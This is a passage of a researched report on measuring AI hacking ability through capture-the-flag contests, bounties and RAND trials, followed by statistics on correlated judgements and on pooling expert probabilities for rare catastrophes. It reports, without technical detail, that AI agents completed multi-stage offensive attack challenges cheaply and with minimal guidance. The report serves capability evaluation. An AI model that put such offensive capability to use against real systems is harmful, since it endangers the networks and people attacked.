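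Hack The Box found that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human teams, or 1.7 times among teams that solved at least one challenge. The higher figure averages the ratios for individual challenges, so a challenge that few human teams solved can raise it a lot. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, because teams chose which side to enter. The top human team solved all 36 challenges.

In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) details how he improved his score in the NeuroGrid contest by working through five combinations of model and harness. A free model solved 8 challenges, and stronger models in the same harness solved 10 more. He then solved 5 more by using a coding editor more interactively, after which Claude Code added 3 and OpenAI's Codex added 4. These counts can't be used to rank the combinations, because each later one worked only on the challenges that were left. But one person still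 obtained much of the variety that a contest is meant to provide.

He finished fifth and attributed part of the shortfall to limited money, time and health. He had been cautious about spending and tried Codex only on the last day, when it solved two hard challenges. When entrants stop for reasons of their own, as Alias did in Cyber Apocalypse, the organiser records a lower score than the agent could have reached.

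### What outsiders are paid for

In late 2024, AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, offered outsiders bounties for new tests of whether AI systems can act dangerously on their own, and for harnesses that improve performance on planning, execution and coding tasks. The programme covered autonomous systems in general, not just hacking. Applicants first submitted a design. Applicants whose test designs advanced to the next stage received £2,000 for computing, then built the test and received the full payment if it met AISI's criteria.

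AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task. It extended the application deadline by two weeks because interest was higher than expected, and set a final submission date of March 2025. It does not appear to have published an account of what it bought or whether the harnesses raised any model's score, so the programme shows only that people will apply for such work.

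At AISI's rates, CAI's $750 prize would have bought about three to six hours of development, far less than it takes to build a serious agent. The contest looks cheap partly because the entrants paid for most of the work themselves. A company may do that for publicity, a laboratory to test its model and a hobbyist for fun, but an organiser that needs to test a particular model can't count on any of them to enter. Those with the best harnesses may also prefer to keep them private, or to compete where winning brings more publicity.

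Some startups do compete elsewhere. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai won a three-month HackerOne contest in summer 2026, using models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Entrants looked for vulnerabilities in the networks of government agencies, banks, airlines and other organisations. The contest is closer to commercial security work than a weekend of puzzles is, and it gives a company a result to show customers.

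Large prizes can attract more serious effort. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws, with $29.5 million in prizes according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, explains that systems could prove they had found a flaw by submitting an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. This made success easy to verify. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, systems in the 2025 final found 54 of 70 known vulnerabilities and 18 real ones that the organisers had not planted. Computing and model use in the final cost about $152 per successful task, or $359,000 in total. The prize money was about 80 times that total, which suggests that most of the cost of a good result is getting people to build the system.

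Buying a harness instead of holding a contest also lets an evaluator test a model that the public can't yet use, and run the same harness again on the next model. An open contest usually comes after release, when the result can no longer inform the decision to release.

### Laboratories as contestants

Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests during 2025. The challenges were new, so Claude could not have seen the answers in training, and its results could be compared with those of the human entrants. In the two stages of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), teams protect a network from live attackers. The other contests consist of separate challenges.

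| Contest in 2025 | Claude's place | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| CCDC regional qualifier, February | 10th of 28 | (network defence) |
| PicoCTF, March | 297th of 10,460 | 32 of 41 |
| AI vs Humans, March | 30th of 161 | 19 of 20 |
| CCDC regional final, March | 6th of 9 | (network defence) |
| PlaidCTF, April | not ranked | 0 |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | not ranked | 0 |
| Airbnb, June | 39th of about 180 | 15 of 30 |

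The easier contests alone would have been misleading about how Claude compared with the best hackers. It did well against the high-school students at PicoCTF but solved nothing at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier three to five weeks later. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing, so a zero there rules out elite skill but little else. At the Airbnb event, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and only two more over the next two days, which suggests extra time with the same set-up would have helped little.

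The harness affected performance here too. At PicoCTF, Claude made its slowest progress when a researcher copied challenges into a chat window by hand, and it did much better with direct access to a standard set of security tools. In one defence contest, it never managed to log on to a server that displayed an animated aquarium to every visitor. The animation filled the model's working memory, so the harness summarised the session and passed it to a fresh copy of Claude, which lost track of the attempt to log on. Repeating the attempt would not have helped unless someone noticed that the animation was causing the problem.

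Anthropic acknowledges that Claude and the human teams did not compete under equal conditions in the defence contests. In the qualifier, the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than the human teams, and in the final, Claude did not have to protect physical devices such as cameras.

Later in the year, Palisade entered GPT-5 in elite contests. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that it finished 25th in one of the hardest events of 2025, ahead of 93% of the humans. The teams just above and below it ranked third and seventh in the world. Claude had scored zero in different events, so the comparison is loose, but this was another strong result for an in-house team. In November 2025, a general-purpose model with off-the-shelf tools won a four-hour contest at Florida State University, with 215 points to the best human team's 205 (*STRIATUM-CTF*, 2026). Only 22 teams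 solved any challenge, so the field was much weaker.

### Contests in 2026

*해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports that an AI entrant came 18th in the general division at the July 2026 final of Codegate, an international hacking contest in Seoul. Berkeley RDI Center's *AgentCTF × AgentXploit* (2026) describes a contest for people who build hacking agents, which may be the closest successor to Palisade's idea. The organisers drew the tasks from publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and released some of the tasks as a development set, so entrants could improve their harnesses before the final scoring.

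In some competitions, it has become difficult to say which teams are human. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark had an AI agent. Fifteen teams completed every challenge, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024. The typical solve came about 14 hours into the event, compared with 26 hours two years earlier. Hack The Box does not claim that AI caused these changes, because the challenges, the entrants and their preparation had also changed. Agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags, but that figure excludes any flags that people found with AI help and submitted from their own accounts.

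AI use by contestants undermines one of the main attractions of contests, the cheap human baseline. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) warns that it raises doubts about the validity of rankings. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* found activity in its 2026 competition logs that was too fast for people working by hand, and considers AI the most plausible main reason for broader changes in solving speeds. If Palisade repeated its one-hour estimate today, some of the "human" solving times would probably come from AI. An agent would then look weaker than it is, because humans would appear faster than they are.

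### RAND's retest

A controlled study can stop its comparison group from using AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges, including three complete attacks with several stages each. About half the participants could use AI chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest could not.

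AI access made little measurable difference. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among more technical participants, but the effects were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Half of the participants with AI access encountered at least one refusal from a model.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues later ran Claude Code on the same challenges with the newer models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND, June 2026). It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts without any meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. In the earlier trial, people had worked for up to eight hours with a chatbot.

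The results differed sharply, but three things had changed between the tests. The models were newer, the harness let them run commands themselves, and a researcher supervised an agent, whereas in the earlier test a participant had asked a chatbot for advice. We can't tell from RAND's results how much each change contributed. Running the older models in Claude Code would help to separate the effects of the first two.

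People may hold the models back. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) gave the same new challenges to human teams with an AI assistant and to four autonomous agents, and found that the people often limited what the assisted teams could solve. If this also happened in RAND's trial, the trial was a reasonable measure of what people could do with a chatbot in 2025 but a poor measure of what the models could do.

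Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. This is plausible given how little the researchers contributed, but the retest did not include novices. It also had no defenders, which the researchers say future tests should include.

One model also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the target system. A break-in that security staff have only partly repaired may therefore make the next one easier. The attempts were also not independent, so the later model's time and cost may look better than they would have on a clean system. Evaluators could prevent this by resetting the target after every attempt.

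## What averaging removes and what shared error leaves

Judgements, like repeated attempts, can share a flaw, and we can calculate how much error this adds to their average. Suppose *n* people guess the weight of an ox, and person *i*'s guess misses by *b* + *e<sub>i</sub>*. The bias *b* is the same for everyone on questions of this kind. The error *e<sub>i</sub>* varies with the person and the ox, averages zero over many oxen, and has variance *s*². Any two people's values of *e<sub>i</sub>* have correlation *r*, which is positive if these errors tend to go in the same direction.

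The average guess misses by *b* plus the average of the *e<sub>i</sub>*. To find the variance of that average, add up the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances between different people, then divide by *n*². The mean squared error is therefore

$$b^2+\frac{n s^2+n(n-1)r s^2}{n^2}=b^2+s^2\left[r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

Scott Page of the University of Michigan gives an equivalent formula that uses covariance instead of correlation. Adding more people shrinks only the part divided by *n*, while the terms *b*² and *rs*² stay the same size.

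Suppose the bias is 20 lb and *s* is 60 lb. The typical error of the average, meaning the square root of its mean squared error, is then:

| People | Typical error if *r* = 0 | Typical error if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 lb | 63 lb |
| 10 | 28 lb | 42 lb |
| 100 | 21 lb | 39 lb |
| No limit | 20 lb | 38 lb |

The two permanent terms have different causes. If people always guess 20 lb too high, a statistician with records of past contests can notice this and subtract 20 lb. The *rs*² term comes from things that mislead everybody about one ox, such as a thick winter coat that makes it look heavier. The next ox may have a short coat and look lighter than it is, so there is no constant to subtract.

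The shared part of the error also can't be seen in the spread of the guesses, because it moves them all together. With *r* = 0.3, a hundred guesses would have a standard deviation of about 50 lb. The usual formula for independent data divides this by the square root of 100 to give a standard error of 5 lb, but the average's typical error is 39 lb.

### The effective number of judgements

The *effective number of judgements* is how many fully independent judgements would give an average as precise as that of a correlated group. An average of *m* independent judgements has variance *s*²/*m*. Setting this equal to *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*] and solving for *m* gives

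$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

| Judges | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly. With a correlation of 0.3 between judges, adding an eleventh raises the equivalent number of independent judges from 2.70 to only 2.75.

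An organiser therefore gains more by finding judges who think differently than by finding more judges. Ten people with a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than any number with a correlation of 0.3. But measuring the correlation is difficult because it takes many questions with known answers. For a catastrophe that has never happened, an analyst has to borrow a figure from other questions or guess one. The effective number also accounts only for variance. If all the judges share a bias, averaging does not remove it, even when the correlation is zero.

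### Biases that cancel and biases that don't

Averaging cancels systematic errors only when they point in different directions. If five people guess 30 lb too high and five guess 30 lb too low, the average is exactly right. If nine guess 30 lb too high and one guesses 30 lb too low, the average is 24 lb too high, and adding another hundred people in the same proportions would not change that. Similarly, if all the forecasters on a panel underestimate the speed of AI progress, their average will underestimate it too.

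An experiment with 144 students in Zurich shows how large the remaining error can be. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, 2011) asked the students about Swiss geography and crime, such as the length of the border with Italy and the number of murders in 2006. Before the students saw anyone else's answers, their median was too low on all six questions, by 1% to 61%. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers and so gives less influence to huge ones, was also too low on every question, by 12% to 55%.

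The ordinary mean was too high on all six questions, by 59% to 1,357%, because a few students gave enormous answers. Most students guessed too low, and the high and low errors did not cancel under any of the three methods.

### The diversity prediction theorem

Suppose three people estimate the number of flaws in a program that has 10. They say 8, 11 and 17, so their average is 12 and its squared error is 4. Their individual squared errors are 4, 1 and 49, which average 18. Their squared distances from their own average are 16, 1 and 25, which average 14. Subtracting 14 from 18 gives 4, the squared error of the average.

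This relationship holds for any set of numbers. Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

$$(\bar x-\theta)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\theta)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2$$

Here *θ* is the truth and *x̄* is the average answer. The last term is the variance of the answers, which Page calls diversity. Since it can't be negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the average squared error of the individuals. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out that this advantage is a mathematical fact and also holds for many other measures of error. The measure must be strictly convex, which roughly means that one large miss counts for more than two misses half its size.

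The theorem is an identity, so it is not evidence that diversity helps in a given case. Suppose the third person says 20 instead of 17. Diversity rises from 14 to 26, but the average moves to 13 and its squared error rises from 4 to 9, because individual error increases by more than diversity does. Extra diversity helps only if the new answers pull the average towards the truth, and the theorem can't be used to predict whether they will.

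The theorem also doesn't imply that the crowd is more accurate than every member. In the first version, the person who said 11 was closer to the truth than the average was.

### Majority votes

For a yes-or-no question, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote, which is the case Condorcet studied. If each of 11 voters is right with probability *p* and they err independently, the chance that at least six are right is

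$$\sum_{j=6}^{11}\binom{11}{j}p^j(1-p)^{11-j}$$

If 11 people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 25%. With 101 voters the figures are about 98% and 2%. Adding voters therefore makes the majority more accurate when each voter is right more than half the time, and less accurate when each is right less than half the time.

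Shared error limits how accurate a majority vote can be, however many people vote. Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. Half the time they all repeat one news report, which is also right 60% of the time, and otherwise they judge independently. The majority of 11 voters is then right 68% of the time. Even with unlimited voters, the majority would be right only 80% of the time, because the report is wrong in 40% of the cases where everyone repeats it.

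### Where shared errors come from

*Combining Overlapping Information* examines the common situation in which a decision maker hears from experts whose opinions depend on shared information. If half the variance in each expert's error comes from a single report they have all read, the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Averaging any number of these experts is then at most as accurate as averaging two independent ones.

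Common training has a similar effect even if the experts have read different reports. Engineers who learned to estimate risk from recorded incidents will all tend to miss attacks of a kind nobody has recorded. *Understanding the world collectively*, a lecture published by the Portuguese foundation Bial, also lists shared culture and shared cognitive architecture as sources of common error, and recruiting more people does not easily remove either. Language models trained on much the same text can share errors too.

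The choice of whom to ask can create a bias before anyone answers. An organiser who recruits at a conference on AI risk will mostly hear from people who already worry about it, while one who recruits among people who sell AI products may mostly hear from people who don't. Either panel could be biased even if it were large and its members agreed. Combining the panels would partly cancel their biases, but the result would depend on how many people the organiser invited from each group.

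People also imitate each other. This cause is the easiest to study because experimenters can switch it on and off.

### Experiments on imitation

Lorenz and colleagues seated their students in separate cubicles, in twelve groups of twelve, and had them answer every question five times. The researchers paid students for each answer close to the truth, so students had no reason to conform for its own sake. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's answers on two others, and nothing on the remaining two.

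When students in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment saw other people's answers, their own moved closer together, but the error of the group's average hardly changed. The truth also lay nearer the edge of the group's range, with about one fewer of the twelve answers on its less crowded side than without feedback. Seeing the others' answers also made students more confident. Without feedback, answers barely converged, unlike in the later RAND exercise that Dalkey described.

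The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its results, because the group's average improved slightly. Lorenz and colleagues suggest this was partly an accident of the design. They measured accuracy by the geometric mean, which was too low, but showed students the ordinary mean, which was too high and so drew the answers up towards the truth. The harm was to anyone who used the answers. An official who consulted a group after the fifth round would have seen closer agreement and more confidence, with little or no gain in accuracy.

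The individual students did benefit. The diversity prediction theorem implies that if diversity falls and the error of the average stays the same, the average individual error must fall. If the three people who estimated the program's flaws all settled on their average of 12, the squared error of the average would still be 4, but their average individual squared error would fall from 18 to 4. Even if they all settled on 14, which is worse than their original average, their average individual squared error would fall to 16.

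*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) examines 2,236 group trials from six earlier papers. Answers became more similar in 90% of the trials. In most conditions, people who revised their answers were more likely to improve than to get worse, even when the group's average got worse. The exception was groups built around one central person, where individuals did no better than chance when the average got worse.

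This is useful to people who talk to colleagues before making their own decisions, but less useful to an analyst who wants one estimate of a risk. The analyst will use the average, which can become less accurate even as the members' own estimates improve.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, did identify conditions under which exchanging estimates made a group's average more accurate. According to Penn Engineering's *Penn study wisdom of crowds can prevail*, the experiment had more than 1,300 participants, in networks of 40 and a separate control group. In some networks everyone had the same number of contacts, and in others one person was connected to everyone else.

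The equal networks improved because the more accurate people changed their answers less. Everyone else moved towards them, so the average did too. In the centralised networks, the opinion leaders were more likely to worsen the group's estimate than to improve it. *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) describes this concentration of influence as the key network property for the wisdom of the crowd.

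An open discussion can become centralised just because some people talk more. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) compared 100 groups of 20 people who chatted online for three minutes with 100 groups of the same size who only saw each other's numbers. Discussion improved the average in 54% of groups, and exchanging numbers did so in 45%. Neither figure is distinguishable from chance, so this larger experiment did not confirm that exchanging numbers reliably helps.

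Discussion was more likely to improve a group's average when most people started on the same side of it as the truth. In the example of 8, 11 and 17, the average is 12 and the truth is lower, so two of the three people are on the same side as the truth. If each person is equally likely to dominate the discussion and pull the average slightly towards their own answer, the average has a two-thirds chance of improving. In the new experiment, discussion improved 69% of groups when most people started on the same side as the truth, and 40% when most started on the other side. In a reanalysis of older data, the figures were 66% and 36%. The starting position made little difference in groups that only exchanged numbers.

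Groups were more likely to improve if their most talkative member started on the truth's side. But talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones, so whether listening to them helped was close to chance. The participants were anonymous strangers. The effect could be stronger in a real committee, where people may defer to a senior member who is no more accurate than the rest.

An organiser can't use this rule to decide whether to hold a discussion without knowing which side of the average the truth lies on. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, offer a guide that needs only the initial answers. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups in which a few people had most of the influence did better than groups with equal influence when a few initial answers were far higher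 than the rest, but worse when the answers were closer to a bell curve.

Giving a randomly chosen leader more influence can improve a group's estimate, because a few wild answers can dominate an average and the leader probably isn't one of the people who gave them. Equal influence is therefore not always best. But this is a weak argument for putting somebody in charge, because the analyst could get much of the same protection by using the median.

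The results conflict partly because some researchers measured individuals and others measured the average. The average improved when the most influential people pulled it towards the truth, either because accurate people held firm or because most of the group was already on the right side. Exchange has no such benefit when everyone is wrong in the same direction. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* notes that a biased crowd then clusters more tightly around the wrong answer.

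The form of the feedback seems to matter less. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found comparable improvements whether people saw all the other estimates or only their average. Further rounds of feedback may also add little. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes one set of online estimation games for groups of six in which the median individual error, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange and to 9.8 after the second.

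### When one skilled judge beats the crowd

A single judge beats the crowd if her typical error is smaller than the shared error that averaging leaves behind. In the ox example with a correlation of 0.3, a hundred people have a typical error of 39 lb, and adding more people with the same correlation can't reduce it below 38 lb. A butcher with a typical error of 35 lb would beat any such crowd. If the hundred people's errors were independent, their typical error would be 21 lb, which is better than the butcher's.

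The butcher should still pay some attention to the crowd. Pilgrim and Becker show that if his errors are independent of the crowd's, the best weight for his own guess is

$$w=\frac{\sigma_{\text{crowd}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{expert}}^2+\sigma_{\text{crowd}}^2}$$

where *σ* is the typical error of each. This gives his own guess a weight of 55% and the crowd's average 45%, and reduces his typical error from 35 lb to 26 lb. If his errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the crowd's, the best mixture only reduces it to 32 lb.

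In the trials that Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed, even people in the most accurate quarter were more likely to improve than to get worse after seeing or discussing others' answers. Pilgrim and Becker judged each person's accuracy from other questions, so that one lucky answer couldn't make somebody look like an expert. But the top quarter is a broad group, so the result may not hold for somebody far more accurate than everyone else.

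Finding the butcher in advance is harder. Choosing the person with the best score on a few past questions partly selects for luck. Averaging several people with good records reduces the risk of relying on a lucky guesser and cancels some of their individual errors. If five butchers each had a typical error of 35 lb, with no common bias and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, their average would have a typical error of 23 lb, smaller than that of one butcher or the crowd of a hundred.

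In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), Mannes, Soll and Larrick ranked judges by a sign of ability, such as accuracy on a few recent questions, and averaged the judgements of the top five. In simulations and 90 existing data sets, this average did well across a wide range of conditions, whereas the average of the whole crowd and the single best judge each did badly in some of them.

Without past scores, an organiser might select people by how they react to others' answers. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites earlier work in which selecting the predictions of people who resisted social influence made the collective estimate more accurate. This may be because people who resist influence tend to be accurate. In the 2017 network experiment, the people who changed their answers least were often the most accurate. But stubborn people can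 also be inaccurate. In the later experiment with 4,000 participants, groups that exchanged numbers improved when their stubborn members were the accurate ones and got worse when they weren't.

A record of accuracy is safer evidence, but nobody has one for a catastrophe that has never happened. An organiser who wants a select panel has to choose members by their accuracy on other questions and assume that the skill carries over.

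## Formulas for combining probabilities of rare events

Rare events are harder to average than the weight of an ox, because experts' answers can differ by a factor of a thousand. Suppose five experts estimate the yearly chance of a national blackout caused by a cyberattack. They answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% and 10%. Five common formulas give very different results:

| Formula | How it works | Result |
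|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the answers and divide by five | 2.5% |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest, then take the mean | 0.87% |
| Median | Take the middle answer | 0.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Average the log-odds, then convert back | 0.41% |
| Extremized pool | Multiply the average log-odds by 1.5, then convert back | 0.026% |

The highest result is about a hundred times the lowest. The mean implies one such blackout about every 40 years, and the extremized pool implies one about every 3,800 years.

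The geometric mean of odds multiplies the experts' odds together and takes the *n*th root:

$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

This is the same as averaging log-odds. The five experts' log-odds are −9.21, −6.91, −5.29, −3.89 and −2.20. Their average is −5.50, which corresponds to a probability of 0.41%. For small probabilities, the method roughly averages the number of zeros after the decimal point.

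*Extremizing* moves a pooled probability further from 50%, or from another starting point, to account for each judge holding only part of the evidence. Multiplying log-odds of −5.50 by 1.5 gives −8.25, or a probability of 0.026%.

### The assumption behind each formula

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the five experts is right and we have no idea which. Each answer then has a one-in-five chance of being the true probability, so the chance of a blackout is a fifth of their sum. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean on these grounds. The same argument applies to a set of models when we believe that one of them is roughly correct.

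Averaging log-odds works well when judges have read much the same evidence but make random errors in turning it into probabilities. Suppose the evidence supports 0.5%, but one judge halves that to 0.25% and another doubles it to 1%. The mean of their estimates is 0.63%, which is too high because doubling adds more than halving takes away. On the log-odds scale the two errors are almost the same size, so they cancel and the result is 0.5%.

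The median requires only the weaker assumption that a typical expert is as likely to be too high as too low, however large the errors are. The trimmed mean suits a panel in which a few extreme answers are probably mistakes, such as misplaced decimal points, and the rest are informative. With only five experts, however, dropping the highest and lowest answers discards 40% of the panel.

### Independent evidence and a shared prior

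All of these averages go wrong if the experts started from the same estimate and then found different evidence. Suppose three experts begin with a *prior* (a probability held before seeing new evidence) of 1%. One learns that the grid's control computers are reachable from the internet, another that a hostile group has practised on similar equipment, and the third that the backup systems failed their last test. Each discovery raises that expert's estimate to 3%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are then all 3%, but somebody who knew all three facts should give a much higher estimate.

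If the three pieces of evidence are independent, both when a blackout is coming and when it isn't, each multiplies the odds separately. The prior odds are 1/99 and each expert's new odds are 3/97, so each discovery multiplied the odds by about 3.06. Applying all three gives

$$\frac{1}{99}\times 3.06^3\approx 0.29$$

which is a probability of about 22%. In log-odds, with *ℓ*₀ for the prior and *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* for expert *i*, the rule is to add up everyone's movement away from the prior:

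$$\ell=\ell_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-\ell_0)$$

Extremizing away from 50% would move this estimate the wrong way. Multiplying the log-odds of 3% by 1.5 gives 0.54%, below the 1% the experts began with, even though all three found reasons for more concern. Extremizing away from the prior by the same factor gives 5.1%, and a factor of 3 gives the full 22%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, a paper on combining forecasts, describes moving away from a prior as the more precise form of extremizing. Satopää and Ungar (2015) likewise extremize away from the average outcome when they combine forecasts of quantities.

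The right factor depends on how much the experts' information overlaps. If all three had read the same report, 3% would already reflect everything they knew, and the factor should be 1. If their evidence overlaps only partly, the factor is normally between 1 and 3. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar model this overlap statistically in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, and argue that differences in information often matter more than random error when people estimate probabilities.

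The prior matters as much as the overlap in the experts' evidence. In the essay's example, two experts with independent evidence each estimate a 25% probability. The combined estimate is 10% if they both started at 50%, but 50% if they both started at 10%. The lower prior gives a higher combined estimate because each expert must have found stronger evidence for the event to reach 25%.

This makes the rule dangerous when nobody knows the panel's prior. If the five experts on the blackout had independent evidence and a shared prior of 1%, the rule would give 0.011%, but with a prior of 0.1% it would give 53%. The rule subtracts the prior's log-odds four times, so a tenfold change in the prior changes the final odds about ten thousandfold. Few analysts could justify a prior precise enough to use the rule this way.

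### Evidence from geopolitical questions

Most of the evidence for extremizing comes from forecasts of political events. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, used the formula

$$t(p)=\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

which multiplies the log-odds by *a*. When *a* is above 1, it pushes a probability away from 50%.

They give two reasons for moving a pooled forecast further from 50%. The first is that random error pulls a mean towards 50%, because somebody whose answer should be 90% can overshoot by at most 10 points but can undershoot by 90. The median avoids this problem. The second is that forecasters hold back because they know they are missing information. If a hundred people each say 60% for different reasons, somebody who knew all the reasons could be much more confident. This caution affects the median as well as the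 mean.

The data came from the first year of a forecasting competition between research teams, in which 1,973 people answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For 80 questions with two possible outcomes, the researchers found the value of *a* that gave the best Brier score. They split the forecasters on each question by self-rated expertise.

| Forecasters and formula | Best *a* | Brier score before | Brier score after |
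|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The less expert group needed more extremizing, as the theory predicts if they felt they were missing more information. After extremizing, their scores were slightly better than those of the more expert group. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar success with a formula that extremizes the average log-odds. The formula beat several widely used methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts.

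These gains are large, but the same factors could make estimates of rare events much worse. Applying the experts' factor of 2.43 to the blackout panel's mean would lower it from 2.5% to 0.014%. Baron and colleagues assume that people who feel ignorant shrink their answers towards 50%, which is reasonable for a question such as whether a minister will resign. Somebody who knows little about national blackouts is more likely to start from how rarely they happen. If she lowers her estimate towards that rate because she is unsure, extremizing away from 50% lowers it further instead of correcting it.

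The researchers also chose each factor using the outcomes of the same questions they scored it on, which nobody can do for a catastrophe that has never happened. Before fitting the factors, they dropped one question as a near miss and another, whose average forecast had been on the wrong side of 50%, as misleading. Dropping the misleading question favours extremizing, because extremizing makes such misses worse. If a rare catastrophe did happen, nearly every forecast of it would be on the wrong side of 50%.

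Even a large set of rare-event questions would be a weak test if the researchers used the Brier score. When no blackout happens, a forecast of 2.5% scores 0.0006 and one of 0.026% scores almost zero. The first forecast is about a hundred times the second, but the difference in their scores is tiny compared with the improvements of 0.016 to 0.057 in the table. Extremizing isn't always right for political questions either. Baron and colleagues later found cases where the best extremizing factor was below 1, presumably because the original judgements were much too extreme.

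*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, supports the broader idea that simple averages leave information unused. It analysed forecasts from geopolitical tournaments and found that simple averaging helped almost entirely by reducing random error. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, also reduced bias and combined what different forecasters knew. This is a reason to find out what each expert knows, but it doesn't tell us whether an average of 0.41% should be raised or lowered.

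### New evidence, zeros and high answers

When new evidence arrives after an analyst has pooled the experts' answers, she can update the pooled figure or ask the experts to update and then pool again. If she pools by averaging log-odds, either order gives the same result, provided everyone agrees on the strength of the evidence. Suppose two experts put the chance of a blackout at 1% and 10%, and then a warning sign appears that is five times as likely if a blackout is coming as if one is not. Averaging log-odds gives 3.2% before the warning and 14.3% after it, in either order. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities rises from 5.5% to 22.5% if she updates the pooled figure, but to 20.3% if the experts update first.

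The mean can be defended against this objection by updating the experts' weights. If only one expert is right, the warning sign is also evidence about which one. The expert who said 10% considered such a sign more likely, so his weight should rise from 50% to 57%. With the new weights, the mean is 22.5% in either order.

If one person answers 0%, the geometric mean of odds is zero, whatever the others answer. If the most optimistic member of the blackout panel had said 0% instead of 0.01%, the arithmetic mean would still be 2.5% and the median 0.5%, but pooling by the geometric mean of odds would give 0%. Very small answers have a similar but weaker effect. Changing 0.01% to one in a billion cuts the pooled probability from 0.41% to 0.041%.

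The mean has the opposite weakness, since one high estimate can raise it sharply. If the most pessimistic expert said 50% instead of 10%, the mean would rise from 2.5% to 10.5%. The geometric mean of odds would rise only to 0.63%, and the median and trimmed mean wouldn't change.

Averaging log-odds can also give inconsistent answers when a risk has several causes. Suppose two experts estimate the chance of human extinction this century. One gives 2% to a pandemic and 0.02% to nuclear war, and the other swaps the two figures. If only one of the two can happen, both experts put the total at 2.02%. Averaging the log-odds for each cause gives 0.20% each, or 0.40% in total, but averaging the log-odds of the experts' totals gives 2.02%. Averaging the probabilities themselves gives 2.02% either way.

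The essay makes the same objection using three events, exactly one of which must happen. Their pooled chances add up to 97%. A commenter replied that an analyst can rescale the chances to add up to 100%. The essay's author answered that the estimate for one event would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about the other two.

### Means and geometric means for extinction risk

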